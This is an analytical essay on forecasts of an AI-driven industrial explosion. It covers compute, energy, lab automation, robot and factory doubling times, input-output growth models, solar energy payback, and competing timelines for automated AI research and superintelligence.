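In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an advance about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that continued, software could provide about four such advances, chip technology two more, and chip production between two and five.

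The software estimate is the largest and very uncertain. It assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a person's learning, and the further factor of 10^7 is mostly a guess. The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics, but only the first factor of 100 relies on the current kind of chip. The remaining factor of 10,000 would probably require new manufacturing methods and therefore new factories.

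What becomes scarce depends on how far software improves before the software loop stops. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. The supply of chips then limits AI progress, and the hardware loops start fairly slowly. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. That AI shortens the delays in designing chips and building factories so much that the hardware loops take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

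### Energy

More chips need more electricity. More efficient chips could ease an energy shortage for a while by doing more with the same supply, but after that, somebody has to build power stations, transmission lines and the factories that supply them. Kording and Marinescu's essay reports that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete. Robots could shorten these projects by working day and night, and could relieve a shortage of electricians and builders.

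For the foreseeable future, the speed of construction matters far more to the number of robots than the supply of sunlight does. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects energy rather than raw materials to set the ultimate limit on how many robots the Earth can support, but that limit is remote. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. If 5% of it powered humanoids that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be about 10^14 of them, or more than 10,000 for every person alive.

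### Laboratory experiments

Much of science is manual work. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* describes Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard who implants tiny lenses in the brains of mice. First-year students can spend half an hour just getting an anaesthetised mouse into the frame that holds its head. An error of a few millimetres ruins the experiment, and Chahyadinata finds it hard to explain how to aim correctly because every skull is slightly different.

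Laboratories have used automation since 1957, when the AutoAnalyzer allowed one technician to run 60 blood tests an hour. Automation works well for fixed procedures but fails when a cap sticks or a tube is out of place. Manufacturers have automated only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use. The automated versions can also be expensive. An automated centrifuge costs about $80,000, compared with $2,000 for an ordinary one.

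Medra AI, a Californian startup, wants general-purpose robots to use the cheap instruments that laboratories already own. Its founder, Michelle Lee, plans to switch from industrial arms to humanoids within three years. Ken Goldberg called that plan "science fiction" because roboticists are not close to reproducing human dexterity. Lee then estimated that full human dexterity was five to ten years away and said the company would start with easier work. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, thinks a laboratory needs a skilled hand, which could hang from the ceiling, rather than a humanoid.

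If Lee is right about the easier work, robots could soon run many more routine experiments. They would help less with experiments that take a long time. If a mouse study requires two days of surgery and six weeks of observation, a robot that did the surgery instantly would shorten the study by less than 5%. More robots could run a hundred such studies at once, but could not speed up a series in which each study depends on the last.

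Clinical trials have the same problem and also need volunteers, whose numbers grow slowly. Better AI could reduce the number of trials by choosing better drugs to test, and might replace some animal studies with simulations. The next limit in medicine may therefore be patients and time more than robots.

### People as hands for AI planners

Robots would most directly relieve a shortage of physical labour, but AI could first make human workers more productive. Forethought calls this stage AI-directed human labour. AI would advise individual workers, use recordings of their work to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large projects as conditions change. It might, for example, guide an inexperienced student through Chahyadinata's surgery.

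Forethought estimates a tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying three gains (2 × 3 × 2 = 12) and rounding down. Some evidence supports each gain, but each could easily be smaller.

The first doubling comes from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best. Labourers in the United States earn $13 to $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. A doubling is therefore at the top of the measured range, although Forethought expects AI advice to take some people beyond today's best. Advice can pass on knowledge, but workers still need practice, and some need more strength.

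Studies of early chatbots found much smaller gains. Kording and Marinescu cite productivity increases of 15–56% in particular jobs, but time savings of only about 3% among Danish users and 5.4% among American users. The saving across all American workers, including those who did not use AI, was 1.4%. These tools mostly helped with desk work, so the studies are weak evidence about an expert AI that watches a welder. They do suggest that large gains in selected jobs can amount to smaller gains across the whole economy.

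The threefold gain from better-run firms is the largest and the least certain. Forethought bases it on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Some of that advantage comes from management, which AI could improve at other firms, but some probably comes from better machines and from hiring better workers. Firms can't get new machines from advice alone, and the gain from better workers is already included elsewhere in the estimate, so it would be counted twice.

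The final doubling comes from office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. Kording and Marinescu report that 44% of American jobs are manual, so moving everyone else into manual work would multiply the manual workforce by 2.3. But the new workers would have to share the existing tools and vehicles. If labour and equipment have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, the larger workforce would raise physical output by only about 40%. Running the equipment through the night would allow a larger gain.

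If the three factors are 1.5, 2 and 1.4, physical output rises about fourfold instead of tenfold. Even a fourfold rise takes 70 years at 2% a year, the rate at which US income per person has grown since 1870, according to Conversable Economist.

Kording and Marinescu's formula provides another check on Forethought's figure. The gains from better workers and better firms, which together amount to sixfold, come from applying more intelligence to the same bodies and machines. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.6, more intelligence could raise output at most 2.8-fold. At 0.7, the manufacturing estimate that Epoch AI's researchers cited, the maximum is a little over fivefold. Forethought's figure is therefore optimistic but not absurd, and much of the disagreement comes from a small difference in the elasticity, which is uncertain.

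This gain happens only once, whatever its size. When everyone is working as well as human bodies and equipment allow, further growth in physical labour requires machines. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years but needs about 92 years to take over the physical work, so people remain the limit for a long time.

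That gap of roughly 80 years follows from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that compute grows about 22% a year. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the gap would be seven years. On the other hand, Bara's model leaves out the time needed to design and build robot bodies.

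### Permission

Some delays come from rules and schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the FDA must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Better AI or robots would not have shortened that notice period.

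Delays like this become more important as everything else speeds up. Suppose a factory needs six months for permits and then the average 25.6 months for construction, so permits account for 19% of the total. If AI and robots make construction ten times as fast, the project takes less than nine months, and permits account for 70% of it. Further improvements in robotics would then save little time.

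Governments can change their rules, and would have strong reasons to if rivals were growing faster. Davidson and colleagues expect countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger part in an explosion that depends on factories than in one that depends on software. If one country is slow to approve construction, it might therefore move elsewhere.

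### How hard the technologies are to build

Forecasters have given much more attention to how capable AI might become than to how hard particular technologies would be for it to build. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) argue that this leaves half of the subject almost unstudied. They quote the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

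Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after taking over AI research. They are less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing standing between the world and such technologies. They propose a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards.
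2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they think, and what machines they can use to act on the physical world.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Other approaches address different questions. GDP forecasts, for example, do not predict when a particular technology will arrive. Fruit fly populations can double within days, which shows that some physical things can grow that fast, but this is weak evidence about factories. The closest precedent is exploratory engineering, in which researchers produce detailed designs for things nobody can build yet. Denain and Ho want researchers to add explicit assumptions about AI and vary them. The only public example they know of is Binder's study of how fast robots could expand a solar power system.

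Denain and Ho defend the method against the charge that the future is too uncertain. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites, about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes. Both examples also concern whether a technology was possible, and a reader at the time could not have learned from either how long it would take. The third step of the method is therefore harder than these precedents suggest.

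Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Denain and Ho reply that analysts can start by considering a billion AIs that are each as good as top human experts. If those AIs could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. But if they couldn't, a smarter AI might still find a route that they would miss.

Inference Magazine similarly complains that forecasts of rapid progress in robotics rarely specify which problems AI has to solve. An analyst applying the method to robots might start with a hand that can wire machinery for ten hours a day and last a year without repair, then assume a million AI engineers and a thousand workshops. The number of workshops would probably matter more than the number of engineers, because prototypes would still take time to build and test.

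## Robots that build robots

Once cognitive labor is abundant, physical output can grow only as fast as the supply of machines. In an industrial explosion, machines make more machines, so their number no longer depends on human workers. Forethought measures the speed of this process by the robot doubling time, which is how long the world's stock of robots and other automated machines takes to double. The latest doubling took six years. In a 2025 Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling after full automation would take about one year.

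### A network that copies itself

A whole network of factories has to copy itself, rather than a single robot. One factory might wind a robot's motors using machines from a second factory and wire from a third, which buys its copper from a smelter. The network also needs its own mines, power stations, and machine tools that can make other machine tools.

Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the early machines to be humanoids, because most existing equipment suits human operators. Later machines could take whatever shape works best. Robots would make up only a small part of what the network produces. Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) models the fastest-growing economy that machines could run. In that economy, construction accounts for about 20% of output, machinery for 17% and robots for 1.4%.

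Davidson and Hadshar expect this explosion to be slower than the intelligence explosion. A company that has trained a good AI system can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build its first million robots. Robot technology also improves more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, they suggest an equivalent doubling takes one to four years. They base this range on figures from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year and later reported a fall of 40%.

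### Two estimates of the first doubling

Both estimates assume today's physical technology, together with abundant AI that controls machines as well as people control their own bodies.

In the first, the doubling time is the value of the physical capital divided by the value it adds in a year. American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of factories and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value:

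5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they think this has a small effect because determined builders can be quicker. The calculation also leaves out the cost of human labour, very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. Superhuman management might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

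The second estimate is the time a humanoid robot takes to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 of work. Commercial humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, so the note assumes $100,000:

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

The five-month estimate is too fast, mainly because of the factories. A robot's cost includes only a small charge for the factory, since the owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, a whole new factory is needed in that year, and the charge rises tenfold. If doubling takes two years, the charge rises fivefold, but each robot also has nearly five times as long to earn the money as in the five-month estimate. (The note gives six times, but 24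 months is 4.8 times five.) A five-month doubling would also require builders to put up factories in weeks instead of one to two years.

These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, assuming that human thinking makes up half the current cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. The result is again a year or less, though they trust this method less than the first.

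The note is inconsistent about the doubling time, which is on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Without counting possible savings from AI, the two methods give a doubling time of between one and about two years.

### Checking the figures

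The note gives the manufacturing figures in billions, but the unit should be trillions. Manufacturers added $2.668 trillion in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series. This error does not affect the ratio. The note's summary table also has both formulas upside down, which could mislead readers more. Value added divided by capital (0.48) and a robot's yearly earnings divided by its cost (2.4) give doublings per year, not years per doubling.

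The capital figure is harder to confirm. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* series puts all private nonresidential capital at $33.7 trillion in 2022. The $5.4 trillion figure would be 16% of that, which is plausible. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* lists only $2.37 trillion of property, plant and equipment for manufacturing corporations at the end of 2025. Dividing that by the year's value added of $2.90 trillion gives a doubling time of ten months instead of 25.

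Company accounts record what firms originally paid, less depreciation, which makes old factories look cheap. The larger figure is therefore a better guide to the cost of building new ones. It may still be too low if, like the Bureau's total, it is a net figure, because net figures also subtract wear, which a new factory doesn't have.

Manufacturing is also a poor stand-in for the whole network. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from industries whose mines, power stations and railways are missing from the $5.4 trillion. Much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, is useless to robots. The payback calculation is weak for a different reason: it values a robot's work at human wages, which would probably fall once millions of robots were competing for the same jobs.

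### Growth rates from input-output tables

Binder avoids most of these problems by treating the entire US economy as the thing that copies itself. Government input-output tables record what each of 398 sectors buys from every other sector, and companion data show how much equipment each one uses and how fast it wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such a system. In simplified notation, it is the largest g for which the sectors' outputs, x, can satisfy

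x = Mx + Wx + gKx

Here Mx is the materials and services that production uses up, Wx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment needed for growth. Nothing goes to consumers. In a one-sector example, producing a dollar of output a year requires a dollar of equipment, uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment. The remaining 50 cents buys new equipment, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months.

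The table shows Binder's results for the real economy, with factories staffed around the clock. Each row adds one more cost to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace the workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Higher costs for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
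| Some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

This result supports Davidson and Hadshar's estimate with much better data, and it assumes no improvement in technology beyond the automation itself. It depends more on cheap robots than Binder's August essay suggests. Binder writes there that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in the series that increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

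Production methods could also change. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the offices and services that exist only for human staff, brings average plants closer to the best ones, and builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, because its later output is tiny compared with the economy by then. Some old methods would also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, which would be the scarce input. Together these changes give doubling times of four to eight months, though Binder is unsure how far several of them could go.

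All of these rates are conditional on full automation. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder similarly argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

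### Starting from today's factories

The first doubling would take much longer than 14 months, because the present economy produces a lot of housing, retail space and health care but not much machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change sector by sector while keeping household consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy production, which he uses as a measure of the economy's overall size, takes four to five years to double under the most plausible assumptions. If half of output goes to investment and construction delays average six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

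Davidson and Hadshar hope that existing factories could switch to making robots and so speed up the early doublings. In Binder's model, industries can already redirect what they produce. When he also lets them scrap buildings and equipment and reuse the components, the gain is a few months at most, because most existing capital is either housing or in use making things that people need.

The model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder compares this with a 2025 Epoch AI study of supply chains for humanoid parts, which found that yearly production of 5–15 million by 2030 was plausible if demand suddenly surged. Manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoids in 2025, so reaching that range would mean doubling production every six or seven months for five years. Epoch AI found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for more mature kinds of robot.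 At those rates, humanoid production in 2030 would be between about 175,000 and 830,000.

Recent American experience suggests how quickly factory construction can expand when money is available. Spending on manufacturing buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then slipped to $219 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series. The yearly changes in the bureau's *Real Private Fixed Investment* series imply that, after inflation, spending grew about 2.2-fold by 2024. So it took nearly three years to double the rate of building, which is easier than doubling the number of factories. Manufacturers' value added rose by less than 9% between 2022 and 2025, even before subtracting inflation.

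That boom relied on human builders, and robots that worked all night could build faster. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. But smartphones, solar panels and the Shanghai factory all got their steel, machines and power from a much larger economy, and there isn't one when the whole industrial base has to double.

### How each doubling could speed up the next

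If robot technology stays the same, the doubling time stays the same. If robots and their factories cost half as much to make, a given stock of machines can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience, which is called an experience curve. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, for example, costs halve after about three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable curve for robots, so they collect figures from other sectors.

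| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

From these figures, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. ARK Invest does not publish the data behind its figure. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy measure doublings of research spending, not of production. Applying them to robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

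Suppose that costs halve every three doublings and that the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each:

3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ = 5.25 years

After nine doublings there are 512 times as many machines. If the pattern continued forever, the total time would approach 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years, when the number of machines would become infinite. This limit is sensitive to the experience curve. It would be two years if costs halved with every doubling, and ten years if they halved every five doublings.

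Old industries would slow the acceleration well before that. By 2025 the world had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so ten doublings of cumulative production would take the total to only about 100 million. People have made steel and concrete in enormous quantities for more than a century, so each doubling of their cumulative production requires far more output. The cost of a robot might therefore fall sharply while the cost of the building around it hardly changed. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of equipment with a poor experience curve could delay everything else.

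AI engineers might learn more than people do from each robot they make. Learning ten times as much would be equivalent to a little over three extra doublings of experience, which would roughly halve costs on the same curve. This would be a one-off gain, and later doublings would speed up at the same rate as before. The curve would become permanently steeper only if the AI's advantage kept growing as the technology became more complicated.

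### What construction delays do to the series

The six-year limit also assumes that new machines start work the moment somebody pays for them. The third part of Binder's series gives a simple formula for what happens when they do not. If machines produce their own value μ times a year, and each new factory starts work after a delay τ, the growth rate g satisfies

g = μ · e^(−gτ)

When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to μ. When the delay is long, better technology helps much less. With a six-month delay, raising μ from 1 to 10 increases g less than fourfold.

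The next table applies this formula to the series above. In both cases the first doubling takes a year and μ doubles after every third doubling.

| Doublings | Each takes, with no delay | Each takes, with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 4.9 months |
| 10–12 | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 13–15 | 0.75 months | 2.6 months |
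| Total for all 15 | 5.8 years | 7.6 years |

The delay adds less than a year to the first nine doublings, but it means that infinitely many doublings no longer fit within six years. Later doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, so growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the number of machines would stay finite at every date, as in Ord's analysis of generation times.

Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a large building in three to six months. Because materials arrive throughout the project, the average delay would be about half as long. Some steps take a minimum amount of time, such as hardening concrete, curing furnace linings, and reducing the number of faulty chips at a new chip factory.

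Energy limits would end the series even if the delays were zero. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, which allows 10 to 13 doublings unless machines become more energy-efficient. Their own calculation of the final speed assumes a billionfold increase, from the number of humanoids at the start to the 10^14 that sunlight could support. It implies final doubling times between a few days and less than a second. The sub-second figure is a sign that the method has been extended beyond the range where it is reliable. If the whole industrial base grows 1,000- to 10,000-fold and costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to between two and a half and five weeks.

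### Solar power that doubles within weeks

A power source has to produce enough energy to build a copy of itself before it can double, and the time this takes is called its energy payback time. Today's large solar installations take about a year. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system that would take about ten days.

Most of the material in a solar panel today is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubles every few months does not need panels to last that long, so Binder designs one to last a year. It is a thin plastic film that machines unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a class of crystal that works in layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At night, power comes from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. Aluminium cables carry power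 up to 1,000 kilometres. With today's methods of making the materials, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days.

The factories that make the panels and cables take energy to build too, and the faster the economy grows, the less each factory has produced by the time the next one is due. Binder combines the two costs in one equation:

gT + g²B = 1

T is the payback time of 10.4 days, and B, which reflects the energy embodied in the factories, is 154 days². Solving for the growth rate gives about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with and without batteries and long cables, it stays between about ten days and a month, even if transport adds as much as 12 days at every step in the supply chain.

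Several parts of the design are unproven. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. The assumed efficiency of 25% is close to the laboratory record of 28%. Binder used an AI model to work out the lightest factories that could do each job. In the design, the trucks and other vehicles for the last leg of delivery recover the energy put into them 19 times as fast as today's trucking industry does. However, the ten-day figure is a sum over many materials, so an error in the figure for any one of them would not change it much.

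This limit applies to one sector, and the rest of the economy may grow more slowly. With present production methods, making energy free would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the solar design. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

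### Flies, rats and very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how quickly self-copying machines could eventually double in number. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their population can double in little more than a day, because in warm conditions they grow from egg to adult in seven days and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

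A fly, however, starts with food that other organisms have already made, while a factory has to start with rock. Microalgae are a better comparison because they need little more than sunlight, water and simple nutrients, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, they cannot generate electricity, move energy over long distances or form large, stable structures. Biology also doesn't set a firm limit on how quickly factories could double, since evolution did not select for the fastest way to build them.

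Small organisms multiply quickly partly because they have a lot of surface for their size and can take in material faster. The same should apply to machines. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that most industrial processes run five times as fast when the equipment is five times smaller, with exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. A machine shop of that size could copy itself in about five weeks. Each product would have only 1/125 of the normal mass, but the miniature economy could multiply first and build full-sized machines afterwards.

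The last and most extreme stage in Forethought's account is nanotechnology, with machines that build things on an atomic scale. If AI could invent it early, the stage of large robot factories might be short or unnecessary. Nobody has built such machines, and they would still face limits on energy. Binder finds that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would still take weeks to double, because batteries and cables would require about as much energy as before. If every machine used its power on the spot, he cannot rule out doublings within several days.

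### Minerals, chips and buyers

Mining is only about 1% of American output, so costs there could rise a lot without slowing the economy much. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 would double in about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. Binder's August essay gives a figure closer to two years.

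Shortages of rare elements could become a problem later. Building 100 terawatts of Binder's solar power system, a few doublings beyond present world power, would take more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other solar cells might work without caesium. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics firms would use less gold as the price rose, but Binder's replies give no estimate of how much they could cut their use.

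Another commenter thought that advanced chips were the most likely bottleneck, because chipmaking is extremely complex and new factories take so long to build. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long delays by starting more factories at once. He added that the tables combine chips with other products, which might hide a problem. This is a serious gap, because only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the best chips, and more factories do not help if ASML cannot supply them. A third commenter suggested that robots could use older kinds of chip, which would be much easier to mass-produce. Older chips would work for controlling motors, but less well for running the AI.

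Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because people whose jobs are automated can move into the remaining ones. This assumes they can learn the new work. If that work is repairing chip-making equipment, former shop assistants would need several years of training before they could help.

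A reader of the same post asked who would buy a new car every other day. This is not much of a problem for the first few doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, growth would need another purpose. Other commenters suggested arms races and projects to remake the world, neither of which has an obvious upper limit. The reader replied that these were very particular scenarios and not a normal extension of today's economy.

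## Forecasts that order the steps differently

Forecasters who agree that machines will eventually do most work disagree about the order of the steps. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known timetable with software first and robots soon after. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an online post from August 2026, AI takes over AI research first, but robots come before the software explosion. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected automation to spread across the whole economy without a separate software explosion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to set the pace, however capable AI becomes.

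| View | Date of forecast | Order | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, then robots | April 2025 | AI research, superintelligence, robots | Superintelligence in December 2027; a million new robots a month by the end of 2028 |
| Robots, then software explosion | August 2026 | AI research, robots, software explosion | AI research automated in 2028–2032; robots widely useful in 2030–2034; software explosion by 2050 at the latest |
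| Broad automation | 2025 | Many kinds of work, as hardware, data and software improve together | All remote work automated by about 2045 (Erdil) or 2040 (Besiroglu) |
| Adoption | November 2026 | Capable AI first, large effects later | Depends on how fast organisations change |

### Software first, robots soon after

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has AI that can do the job of its best programmer by March 2027 and of its best researcher by August. By December it has artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues dated each step by estimating how long people would take if they worked only on software, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of its best system thinking about 50 times as fast as people, but they make algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as before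 because the company is short of compute for experiments.

In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive ordinary regulations and AI plans the factories. Displaced office workers move in for high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, as in Forethought's stage of AI-directed labour. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The scenario models this buildup on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It notes that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a fully automatic version of the zones would double in about a year.

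In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence, which is about 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025. Binder's model starts from today's factories and has about 20 million robots four years after full automation. The scenario would pass that total in the third year even if production never rose above a million a month. Part of the difference is that Binder assumes present production methods, while the scenario's AI designs much better robots and factories. Even so, the robot forecast is bolder than the software forecast and has less evidence behind it.

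Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This range doesn't account for slower growth in compute and staff.

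In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Three months later the same group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It therefore put the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7-fold, or 80% of one doubling (2^0.8). That speed-up put the real world five months ahead of the scenario, and even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

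All of them now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would let it take over all white-collar work.

The group reached similar dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research work gives late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

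These methods are less independent than they look, because several use the METR estimate or other figures about the same company. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old rate. At the low end of that range, 80% of the acceleration is only about 1.2-fold, the same as the figure for May. The new evidence is only about AI research, so it changes the forecast date of superintelligence but doesn't show how quickly robots would follow.

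### Robots before the software explosion

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* also expects AI to automate AI research soon, but argues that AI could then take two decades to set off a software explosion. The argument depends on the difference between reasoning and learning. A language model can reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but it gains a deep new skill only when somebody trains the next model. In the post, AI takes over that process by finding gaps in its abilities, creating practice tasks and ways to mark them, and training a successor that can do the tasks.

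Such a system could eventually learn any job. Each round would still take weeks or months, because most of that time is spent waiting for the chips to finish computing, so removing people would save little. Smaller models would train faster, but according to the post, even the leading models of 2026 are probably not quite good enough to run the process.

More compute would shorten each round. The post expects growth in compute to weaken from 2028 and to slow sharply from about 2032, as the industry runs short of skilled workers and of the machines that print chips. By then companies will also be retiring old chips nearly as fast as they add new ones. The next thousandfold increase therefore has to wait for robots:

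1. In 2028–2032, AI takes over AI research but still learns slowly.
2. In 2030–2034, it makes robots useful for most kinds of work.
3. Manufacturers spend three to five years converting to robots, much as the chip industry reorganised itself after ChatGPT. By 2034–2039, robot-run industry can build as much compute as human industry can.
4. That industry doubles every year, so by 2044–2050 it can build about 1,000 times as much.

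With that much compute, AI could do centuries of research in months and find whatever it had been missing, such as a way to learn continuously from experience. The software explosion would then begin, probably by 2040–2045 and certainly by 2050.

The post presents this as an upper limit, because someone could have the missing idea at any time. In the comments, its author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032 and rules out any date after 2060, barring a ban, a pause or some other disruption.

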